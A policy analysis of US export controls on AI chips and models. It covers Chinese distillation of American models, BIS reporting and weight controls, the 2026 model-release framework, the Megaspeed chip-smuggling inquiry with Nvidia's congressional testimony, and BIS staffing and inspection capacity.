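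The dates do not fully support this account. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the models that the agencies say DeepSeek copied to build V3 and R1, including GPT-5 and every version of Claude on the list, came out later, so they could only have contributed to updated versions. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 18 days before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. In that time, copying could have improved the last stage of K3's training, but not the much longer main run.

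The reported volumes are also small compared with a full training set. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of what Moonshot used for K2. A small amount of good data can still be very valuable late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or use tools. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not measure how much Chinese developers depend on distilled data.

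Companies also differ in how much they depend on distilling rivals' models. In 2023, ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from doing so and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Better defences against distillation would therefore do little to slow ByteDance, one of the largest Chinese buyers of AI chips.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. It says people unaware of distillation may take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, and that large-scale copying also requires advanced chips. The first reason is sound, but the second is weak when a developer simply trains its model to imitate another model's outputs. Training a model the size of K2 once on 300 billion copied tokens would take less than a day on 2,048 H800s. Chips matter far more for the main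 training run and for reinforcement learning, even if a developer has Claude grade its model's attempts, as Anthropic reported DeepSeek did.

Export-control offices can use these logs beyond the argument about copying, to learn what a foreign developer is working on months before release. The three agencies recommended that model developers and cloud companies compare what they see, because the copiers spread their requests over many services.

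### The reports BIS proposed in 2024

In September 2024 BIS proposed to ask American developers directly. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required reports every quarter from US companies with very large models or computing clusters. The reports would have covered security measures, who held the weights and the results of safety tests, as well as training itself. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have had to include their plans for the next six months, and BIS would then have sent follow-up questions. The thresholds were:

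- **Models:** more than 10²⁶ operations in training.
- **Clusters:** chips linked at more than 300 gigabits per second, with a total peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second.

The cluster threshold corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. A cluster that size, running at 40% of its peak, could train a 10²⁶-operation model in 29 days. Only a handful of companies would have had to report, so the burden would have been low and BIS would have had a manageable number of answers to read.

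BIS would have learned little about Chinese developers from the proposal. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the proposal applied only to "covered U.S. persons". K2's main training run also used about 3% of the compute threshold for models. But BIS would have learned what a given amount of compute can achieve, which would have helped it judge what a foreign developer could do with the same chips. It would also have learned how well American companies protect their weights, which outsiders can hardly estimate.

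President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final.

### The control on model weights

Five days earlier, BIS had published its first export control on model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new control list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company needed a licence to send them to most countries, with an exception for firms headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule also covered some weights that developers produced abroad using controlled chips.

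BIS's control on model weights left out published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one. It would therefore have covered fewer models whenever someone released a stronger open model. To apply it, BIS would have needed to know how much compute each developer had used and how the best open and closed models compared. Developers know their own compute figures exactly, but BIS had no regular way to check them after the reporting proposal lapsed.

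4E091 restricted who could possess a model's weights. A Chinese developer that sent questions to Claude and trained on the answers never received Claude's weights, so the control would not have stopped the copying campaigns. It could have helped against an insider who sent the weights abroad, although theft of trade secrets was already a crime.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed 4E091, the control on model weights, with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. BIS says the rule "has never been enforced", so nobody knows how well the weight control would have worked.

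### The June 2026 framework and the Anthropic case

By then the government had other ways to examine new models and hold them back. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

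Early access lets officials test a model's abilities before anyone else can use them, which neither compute figures nor papers make possible. But a developer whose staff lack security clearances may not know why the government wants to see one model and not another. The administration finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

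The first big test came before the framework was ready. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both models. RUSI, a British defence think tank, says the grounds were concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and a dispute over a flaw that adversaries might exploit to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

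The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic probably had to withdraw the model from Americans too because ordinary account details do not prove a user's nationality. If BIS wants to restrict a model by nationality without shutting it down, developers will need much better information about their users.

A ban on foreign use also fits poorly with BIS's 2014 opinion on software that foreign customers run on American servers. If using a model over a network now counts as an export, every American developer with foreign customers needs to know when the government will treat it as one.

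Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and warns that such limits could slow American developers and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad.

The executive order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both agree. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes a harsher criticism, that the system is "arbitrary" and that the government may have been continuing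 a feud with Anthropic over military use of Claude. The claim about a feud is speculation, and the security concern may have been genuine, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the standard is unpublished.

The episode also gives developers a strong reason to offer officials early access, because it showed that the government can stop a release. But developers have less reason to volunteer bad news about a model if doing so could lead to a sudden ban. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing which findings lead to a delay and how a developer can fix them.

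### Do openly released weights escape export control?

Published model weights are not subject to the EAR, and nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them. Anthropic worries that if copied models are released openly, their abilities will spread beyond any government's control.

A small user also needs few chips to run such a model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold Kimi K2, and two ordinary eight-chip servers are enough to run it. A military laboratory could rent or smuggle 16 chips with little chance of detection. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to stop a determined government agency from using an open model on a small scale.

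Chip controls can still limit large-scale use. A service that processed a trillion tokens a day with K2 would need about 7,500 H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed. Developers also need chips to train their next model, whether or not they publish it.

Restrictions on Chinese open models would do some harm in the United States. Prominent American developers now build products on these models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Open release also lets an export-control office learn a good deal about a model without asking the developer. Its engineers can count the weights, run their own tests and see which chips the published software supports.

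### Is training compute a poor measure of capability?

Those who think training compute is a poor guide to a model's capability can point to Kimi K2. Epoch AI puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, seven times K2's, yet K2 is much better at programming. Developers have found more efficient training methods and better data, and some have copied the outputs of stronger models. The training figure also leaves out the compute a model uses to produce each answer.

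A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore miss many capable models, and more each year. Training compute is a poor basis for ranking developers, and a model below the threshold is not necessarily harmless.

Officials can estimate how much compute a model will use before it exists. A developer has to assemble tens of thousands of chips before it can start a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and large purchases and data centres are hard to hide. Evaluators, by contrast, have to wait for a finished model, and they may miss abilities that a skilled user would find. More compute also tends to produce better results among models trained at about the same time with similar methods.

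Compute is useful for choosing which developers and chip orders to examine, but officials should base any decision to restrict a particular model on tests of what it can do. BIS could also use test results to decide when to lower a compute threshold. If evaluators found that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations had the same capabilities that worried officials in a model trained with 10²⁶, a threshold of 10²⁶ would be about 30 times too high.

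## Getting information from firms without depending on them

An export-control office usually needs a developer's help to judge a model, whether by its training compute or its test results, and the developer stands to gain or lose money from the decision. The office also needs information from chip designers, foundries and cloud companies, which have a similar financial stake. It can still get reliable facts from these firms if it knows who could slant each answer and has a second source to check it against.

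### Ten ways to get information

| Channel | What it yields | How fast | Who can shade the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence files | One deal's buyer, quantity and purpose | With the application; weeks for follow-up questions | The exporter and the buyer |
| Standing reports | The same figures from the same firms each quarter | Up to three months after the event, or more | The reporting firm |
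| Records requests and subpoenas | Invoices, serial numbers and emails about a named customer | Weeks to months | The firm, by how thoroughly it searches |
| Compulsory surveys | Comparable figures from a whole industry | About a year | Every respondent, above all on forecasts |
| Technical advisory committees | Advice on measuring or defining something | Weeks to months | Members' employers |
| Public comments | Unclear wording, costs, side effects | One or two months | Anyone, though rivals can reply |
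| Voluntary disclosure | Violations a firm found itself | Months or years after the event | The firm, by what it leaves out |
| Paid tips | Inside knowledge of hidden conduct | Unpredictable | The informant |
| Outside audits | A check of stock or records | Weeks to months | Whoever chooses and pays the auditor |
| Seconded staff | Technical explanations on the spot | The same day | The employee, who may return to the firm |

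The speeds are rough estimates.

Firms write their own licence applications and standing reports, so an office should look for figures that a firm would benefit from getting wrong. For example, a maker's sales of H200-class chips to China are limited to half its American volume. A maker that reported an American volume of 1 million chips could therefore send 500,000 to China. If the true American figure were 833,000, the limit would be about 417,000, so the overstatement would allow about 83,000 extra chips. BIS could compare the maker's figure with the purchase records of large American cloud companies, which would gain nothing from the error.

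Documents that a firm wrote before anyone asked for them are usually better evidence than answers it writes afterwards. The EAR require exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years and to produce them when BIS asks. But the firm also learns from a request whom investigators suspect. An office can partly hide its interest by asking about twenty customers at once, though it will then have more to read.

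Compulsory surveys cover a whole industry. Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, the government can order companies to answer questions about their production, suppliers and customers. The penalty is up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, which is less than the price of one AI chip. The quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024 for developers of very large models would have relied on this power. Congress has to renew it periodically, and the 2018 renewal ran only to 30 September 2025. An office should confirm that a further extension is in force before planning a later survey.

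Requiring firms to answer doesn't help if they don't know the answer. When BIS surveyed American companies in 2024 about older types of chip, nearly half could not say whether their products contained any from Chinese foundries.

Technical advisory committees are quicker. Most of their members work for companies that the rules affect, and they can tell BIS where a definition would fail in a factory. The committees are a poor place to learn about product plans, because an Nvidia engineer will not describe next year's chip in front of one from AMD. BIS has to ask each chip company about its plans separately and in confidence.

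Companies leave their secrets out of public comments, but rivals and critics can read and answer each claim. However, BIS often receives the comments only after a rule is in force.

A firm that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS in return for a lower penalty. Since 2024, BIS's guidelines have also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a higher penalty. These incentives work best on large firms that expect investigators to find out anyway, but a smuggler's front company has no reason to report itself.

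Someone inside a front company might report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their tips. A $100 million fine would earn an informant $10 million to $30 million, enough to make up for a lost career. But the reward depends on the government collecting the fine, and a foreign shell company may have no money to pay it. The bill would therefore probably attract more tips about American exporters than about the foreign buyers who deceive them. Some rivals and former employees would also exaggerate, so investigators should treat a tip as a reason to request documents.

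An audit's independence depends on how it is arranged. In November 2026 Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company from the smuggling cases, said that it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The inventory may be accurate, but Megaspeed chose the firm and pays it. An export-control office would get a more reliable count if it picked the auditor from an approved list, charged the company and received the report first.

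Engineers on loan from companies can save officials weeks of reading. The Pentagon, for example, can borrow employees from private companies, which may go on paying them. The law bars borrowed employees from seeing non-public information that would be commercially valuable to their company, and conflict-of-interest rules keep them out of decisions that would affect its finances. An Nvidia engineer could therefore explain to reviewers how packaging works but could hardly help them set a chip limit.

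### How the law protects business secrets

Firms are more willing to share product plans and customer lists if they trust the office to keep them secret. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, generally shields licence applications and evidence from investigations against public-records requests, but the Commerce secretary can release them after deciding that this would serve the national interest. An official who leaks trade secrets commits a crime and can be fired and imprisoned.

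Congress is the main exception to this secrecy. The chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can demand the files, and the full committee can publish them if it decides that withholding them would harm the national interest. Firms therefore cannot count on permanent secrecy, as the release of licence records for 879,000 chips showed.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to spot an office's mistakes. BIS could publish totals by country and class of chip, but the market has so few sellers that even a total could reveal one firm's sales to another. If a total covered only Nvidia and AMD, each could subtract its own sales and learn the other's. Waiting six months or a year before publishing would make those figures much less useful to a competitor.

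### Warning a firm with an "is informed" letter

Sometimes the office knows something that a seller does not. BIS can pass it on through an "is informed" letter, which formally tells a company that it needs a licence to ship to a specific customer, as Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, explains. A letter can also name a product or a destination, as the H20 letter did. The procedure is short:

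1. BIS concludes that certain sales carry an unacceptable risk of a forbidden use or of diversion.
2. A senior official notifies the company. If the notice is oral, a written one follows within two working days.
3. From then on the company needs a licence for those sales, even if neither the chip nor the buyer is on a public list.

Letters are fast and discreet, and the recipient can no longer claim ignorance. But they bind only the company that receives them. If BIS had written to Nvidia about a suspicious cloud company, a distributor with Nvidia servers in stock could still have sold to that company, unless it had also received a letter or had its own reasons for suspicion. The Entity List binds every seller, but adding a company to it takes longer and is public.

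A letter can also spoil an investigation, because a buyer whose orders suddenly stop will guess why. If BIS doesn't warn the sellers, investigators may be able to follow the next shipment to its real user, but they may also lose track of it. An office could limit such losses by deciding at the start how many chips it will let a suspect receive before it warns the sellers, and who can raise that number.

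### The official account of the Megaspeed inquiry

The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) gave their account of the case in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

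No charges against Megaspeed were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). A week later, prosecutors charged the electronics executive in the Supermicro case who allegedly worked for Megaspeed.

Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and that it has cooperated with US authorities. According to Evertiq, Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role.

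The rest of the story comes partly from sworn testimony in December 2026 and partly from people whom reporters did not name.

| Date | Event | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | Official statement |
| Late 2024 | US authorities first ask Nvidia for Megaspeed records | Sworn testimony |
| May 2025 | BIS asks for a broad set of sales records | Official statement and sworn testimony |
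| June 2025 | BIS and Singapore officers inspect Megaspeed | Official statement |
| June or October 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed | Official statement for June; sworn testimony for October |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's lawyer contacts the investigators | Sworn testimony for the contact; an unnamed official for the month |
| After the June inspection | The Justice Department takes the lead | Official statement |
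| Late 2025 | Commerce pauses its own work | Unnamed sources |

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) dates a US request for records on Megaspeed to late 2024. If the date is right, Nvidia had a reason to look closely at Megaspeed some months before the request described in the official account.

### When did Nvidia stop selling?

An Nvidia spokesperson said the block dated from June 2025 and was voluntary. According to Gioino, the company pointed out that Megaspeed was not then on the Entity List or covered by an "is informed" letter.

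Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave a different date when two House committees questioned him under oath on 2 December 2026. He said he had ordered the block in October 2025. He was "certain" of October and unsure of anything earlier, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026). His reason was that an Nvidia team had gone to a site in Malaysia to check equipment and could not finish. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that the team heard Malaysian authorities were carrying out their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place.

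A failed check in October cannot explain a decision in June, so either Nvidia made two decisions or one of the dates is wrong. If June is right, the records request in May may have served as an unofficial warning. If October is right, Nvidia did not block the customer until about five months after BIS asked for its sales records.

Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion worth of chips from Nvidia over two years. At a steady rate, it would have bought $800 million worth during the four-month gap, or about 26,000 chips at the average price in the Supermicro case. Actual sales in those months may have been far lower. Nvidia's order system should hold dated entries for both the block and the sales, and an office should ask for them before it publicly repeats a date given by a company.

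The block may also have been incomplete. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter indicated that Nvidia might not have told the server makers that supply its Southeast Asian customers about the block. If so, Megaspeed could still have bought the chips inside those firms' servers.

He also said that in 2025 he might not have suspected smuggling if up to 50 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could not be located. A discrepancy of 50 could be a clerical error for a customer with tens of thousands of chips, but it would be half the stock of a customer with 100. An office that relies on companies' checks should tell them what size of discrepancy to report, because otherwise each company will choose its own threshold.

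### Who in the company knew?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the House committees on 1 December. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why Nvidia had stopped the sales. He repeatedly named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance. Sharpe Research reports that Teter called compliance "a team and companywide effort" and agreed that no single person had been in charge.

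The two men also gave different accounts of what Huang knew about the block. Huang told senators on 3 December that he had learned the reason for it only since his House interview. Teter said he had told Huang about the block "right away", but never clearly said he had explained the reason, so the accounts may be compatible.

On 1 December Huang wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. On 3 December he wrote only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second statement. Neither statement helps investigators much. They get more useful answers by asking what a company shipped, checked and wrote down than by asking what its executives believed.

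According to *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on export controls. BIS could go further and require each large seller to name one person who must answer the agency's questions and sign the answers.

### The lawyer's contact with investigators

Before the hearings, the claim that Nvidia had approached the investigators rested on an unnamed Commerce official. The official told Reuters that Nvidia contacted the investigators in August 2025, asked to meet one of them, and said BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had said it could. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) carries the report.

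Teter's testimony confirmed much of this. He said he had spoken with a Megaspeed lawyer and a Megaspeed executive, and shortly afterwards with Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials. When he asked them about the investigation, they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case.

The committee's Republican majority wrote the summary of this testimony, so its wording should be read with some care. Sharpe Research checked 32 statements that lawmakers made about the interview against the transcript. It confirmed 12, found 14 partly or broadly right but not as worded, could not find three in the transcript, and was unable to check the other three.

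What happened next is less certain. Unnamed sources told the New York Times that Commerce's work stopped late in 2025. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, links the halt to the lawyer's intervention, but the order of events does not show that one caused the other. According to Public Trust Tracker's summary of the Times account, Commerce paused at the Justice Department's request because of the criminal inquiry. Agencies commonly pause for this reason, since two sets of investigators can get in each other's way. According to the same account, the staff declined to meet Nvidia's lawyer, and Kessler told them within hours of seeing the emails to handle the case "strictly by the book".

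BIS says that it conducts all enforcement that way. Nvidia says that, as an American company, it consults Commerce officials to answer questions, provide information and ask for guidance. The testimony does not show that Nvidia learned anything about the investigation or passed anything on to Megaspeed.

Still, soon after talking to the company under investigation, a supplier went through the investigators' boss to ask them about the open case. The investigators refused to tell it anything, but relying on staff to refuse is risky when the caller can mention the head of the agency.

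CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports a broader allegation about Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Unnamed insiders said that dozens of investigations nearly stopped in 2025 and that frustrated staff began taking cases to the FBI, according to Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). The two departments gave a very different picture in their November statement, citing 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations and penalties 18 times those of the previous administration. Those figures do not rule out the allegation, because prosecutors could have charged 17 people even if other cases had stalled, and could have used evidence that Commerce staff took to the FBI. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

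### Nvidia and the terms for selling H200s

While the Megaspeed investigation was open, Kessler also asked Nvidia for help with policy. In early 2026 he sent Teter draft national-security conditions for H200 sales to China. Teter passed them to Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, combined their edits and presented the buyers' position on a call with several US agencies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

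BIS had a sound reason to ask Nvidia, which could find out what buyers would accept faster than any official could. Kessler wanted one set of terms for all licences, and if every buyer rejected them, the licences would lead to no sales and provide no information about how the chips were used.

But it would also earn money from each sale. A lawmaker asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to require certain customer checks only for purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold, and said that detailed checks on smaller users could lead cloud companies to reject the terms. At the average price in the Supermicro case, $1 billion buys about 32,000 chips, more than 40 times the remote-access limit in the November 2026 rule.

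Nvidia also had little information about what happened to its chips after delivery. Evans reports that Teter knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on where the H200s had gone, and could not recall whether the licences required follow-up inspections. Teter said Nvidia shipped relatively few H200s before shipments stopped.

In its heading for this episode, the committee majority says Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. The testimony supports the claim that Chinese firms proposed edits, but it is weaker evidence for how many BIS accepted. BIS could have avoided much of the suspicion by collecting the buyers' objections itself, asking an engineer outside the industry what each change would allow, and recording why it accepted or rejected each one.

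### The case for staying close to industry

Huang told the Senate that smuggling is too complex for any company to stop alone and that stopping it requires "industry and government working in partnership". Nvidia benefits from being seen as a partner, but the record supports his argument.

Officials make mistakes without industry advice, as BIS did when it defined advanced memory chips. Companies can also act sooner than governments, because a seller can stop a shipment the same day. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in 2025, but BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until late 2026.

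The lack of communication in this case went both ways. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its national-security concerns. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, has asked Commerce for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. If BIS suspected Megaspeed in 2024 and gave Nvidia no clear warning, then Nvidia, one of the few companies able to stop the supply, had to infer the agency's concerns from a records request.

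Chip companies also worry that every question they ask will be used as evidence against them. An exporter that is unsure about a customer should be able to call BIS and describe its doubts. If investigators treated each call as an attempt to interfere, exporters would stop calling, and BIS would lose an easy source of leads.

### Rules for contact with firms

An office can keep these benefits if it limits what it tells companies about open cases. A company should be free to give investigators documents and tips at any time. To ask about the case, it should have to write to a lawyer in the office who is not working on it, and that lawyer should tell the company only what it needs to know to obey the law. A senior official who gets a call about an open case would give the caller that lawyer's address and report the call. Under this rule, Kessler could not have sent Teter to the investigators,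 and they would not have had to decide how to answer him.

Separating policy from enforcement is harder. BIS has one arm for licensing and rules and another for enforcement, and both answer to the under secretary. An official negotiating licence terms with Nvidia needs the company's cooperation, and investigating one of its customers may put that cooperation at risk, even if the official acts properly.

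| Arrangement | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One head for both, who may not discuss open cases with companies | Easy to introduce | Depends on the head's restraint |
| One head for both, with a deputy who takes over any case involving a company the head is negotiating with | Keeps expertise in one place | Large sellers are nearly always negotiating something |
| Enforcement in another department | Strongest protection from pressure | Rule-writers learn more slowly how smugglers get around the rules |

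The second arrangement is probably best for most offices if no one can overrule the deputy on those cases. An office could reduce the drawback of the third by having investigators write a short account of each closed case for the people who draft the rules. Moving cases to another department also doesn't guarantee that they will move quickly. The Justice Department took the lead on Megaspeed in 2025 and more than a year later had announced no charges against the company.

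Good records would have resolved much of the argument over Megaspeed. An official who speaks to a company about a rule, a licence or a case could log the date, the people present, what the company asked for and any document that changed hands. A log that leaves out phone calls, text messages and dinners would miss the contacts most likely to cause trouble. Officials should make each entry within a few days, because by December 2026 two Nvidia executives could not remember some important dates from the year before. A later demand to preserve records protects only what people have already written down. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows Scott telling Huang that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

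The office could publish part of the log every quarter, with open cases and trade secrets removed. Nvidia's rivals would then see how often it had met the people writing a rule and could ask for their own meeting.

Finally, an office needs a few advisers who have no stake in its decisions. Engineers at national laboratories and universities are the obvious candidates, although some have research grants or free chips from the companies concerned and should declare them. Retired industry engineers know more about production, but many still own shares in their former employers, and their knowledge goes out of date within a few years. These advisers cannot replace the companies as a source of facts and are most useful for testing what the companies say. If Nvidia told BIS that a lower limit on memory bandwidth would make a chip useless for ordinary business customers, a laboratory could slow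 the memory on a few chips, run typical business software and measure the difference.

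## Staffing the office and sharing information between governments

An outside engineer can tell BIS whether a company's claim is plausible, but BIS's own staff have to notice the claim, check it and act on it. BIS has grown substantially since 2013, but the part that reviews licences has hardly grown.

### Money and people

GAO found in a June 2025 audit that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, to about $190 million, an increase of 52% after inflation. Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 over the same period. Of the 182 new positions, 104 went to a new office that keeps foreign adversaries' technology, such as Chinese software in cars, out of American supply chains. Enforcement gained 76. Export Administration, which reviews licences and drafts rules, went from 217 positions to 218.

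Between 2013 and 2023, the number of licence applications that BIS processed each year rose by 53%, and the number per Export Administration position rose from 114 to 174.

GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. BIS had prepared one in 2016 but stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017, and the employees who worked on it have since left. Officials said that volatile budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. For example, in March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, about a tenth of BIS's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. But BIS also counts its applications without measuring how long each kind takes, so it can't show Congress how many chip engineers it needs.

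TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026, reports that BIS's headcount had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024. Export Administration lost nearly a fifth of its staff, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licences. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. Even if that is true, they took with them knowledge of past cases, which reviewers use as precedents.

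The administration now wants a much larger bureau. The figures for 2026 and 2027 come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) and, for the bureau as a whole, from the law firm Torres Trade Law.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | About $190 million (2024) | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $87 million (2025) | $122 million | $301 million |
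| Enforcement positions | 247 (2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 11 export control officers (2025) | 25 | 65 |

David Peters, who runs export enforcement, argues that the work pays for itself. Peters (2026) reports in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that his unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. This is a fair argument for more investigators, but one or two large settlements can change the total, and the money collected from American exporters is a poor measure of how many chips still reach China.

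The request would add 370 enforcement positions but only 38 engineers and technical experts in Export Administration. Kessler says these experts would do the technical assessments that enforcement cases depend on. With almost ten new enforcement staff for each new expert, cases could be delayed while they wait for an expert to determine whether a seized server needed a licence.

### Licence delays

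BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence in 2025, compared with 60 in 2024 and 38 in fiscal 2023. In its *Annual Report to Congress*, the bureau points out that 62 days is well within the 90-day limit and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. The chip companies' trade association calculated a longer average wait of 76 days for licences to ship chips to allies such as Japan and Britain in the first half of 2025.

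Such an average covers only finished applications, so a case that has been open for nine months does not raise it. People familiar with BIS's data told Bloomberg that the number of licences processed fell by about 25% in 2025, while applications fell by 15%. BIS processed about 30,500 in 2025, which implies about 40,700 the year before. If BIS kept up with applications in 2024, about 34,600 arrived in 2025 and the backlog grew by roughly 4,000. Congress would learn more from the number and age of open cases than from the average.

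Some of the delay may come from BIS's leadership. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles about 120 each working day, so spending five minutes on each would take him ten hours. The person familiar with BIS's operations denied that closer control had caused a backlog. A senior official has good reason to review a sale of 10,000 AI chips, and a threshold based on computing power would send him such sales but not the routine ones.

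Slow processing can also change what a rule requires in practice. BIS had given chip designers in Taiwan and allied countries until 13 April 2026 to apply for approved status under the foundry rule. Four days before the deadline, it extended this to 31 December because it needed more time to process applications, according to S&P Global. Foundries could therefore keep treating these designers as authorised for another eight months, even if they had not applied.

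### How many data centres can officers inspect?

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Only 54 of them, about one for every 565 applications, took place before shipment, when BIS could still refuse the licence.

Officers posted abroad carried out about 88% of the checks. There were 11 such officers in 2025, and dozens of countries had none assigned, according to an amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Kessler's figure of 25 for 2026 may include new posts or other kinds of enforcement officials.

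Those figures allow a rough estimate of how many data centres BIS could inspect:

1. 88% of 1,840 is about 1,620 checks, or 147 for each of the 11 officers, which is about three a week.
2. Sampling 30 servers in a data centre takes longer than visiting a small importer. If it takes as long as three ordinary checks, an officer who did nothing else could inspect 49 data centres a year.
3. Officers also check aircraft parts, machine tools and much else. If they spend a quarter of their time on AI chips, each can inspect about 12 data centres a year.

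Nobody has published a count of the overseas data centres that hold controlled chips. The table therefore uses two assumed totals, 500 and 2,000.

| Officers | Inspections a year | Time to visit 500 sites once | Time to visit 2,000 sites once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 132 | 3.8 years | 15 years |
| 25 | 300 | 1.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 65 | 780 | 8 months | 2.6 years |

Even 65 officers could not visit every site often enough to catch a company that moves its servers between visits. But 25 could visit the 100 riskiest sites three times a year, so the choice of sites matters as much as the number of officers.

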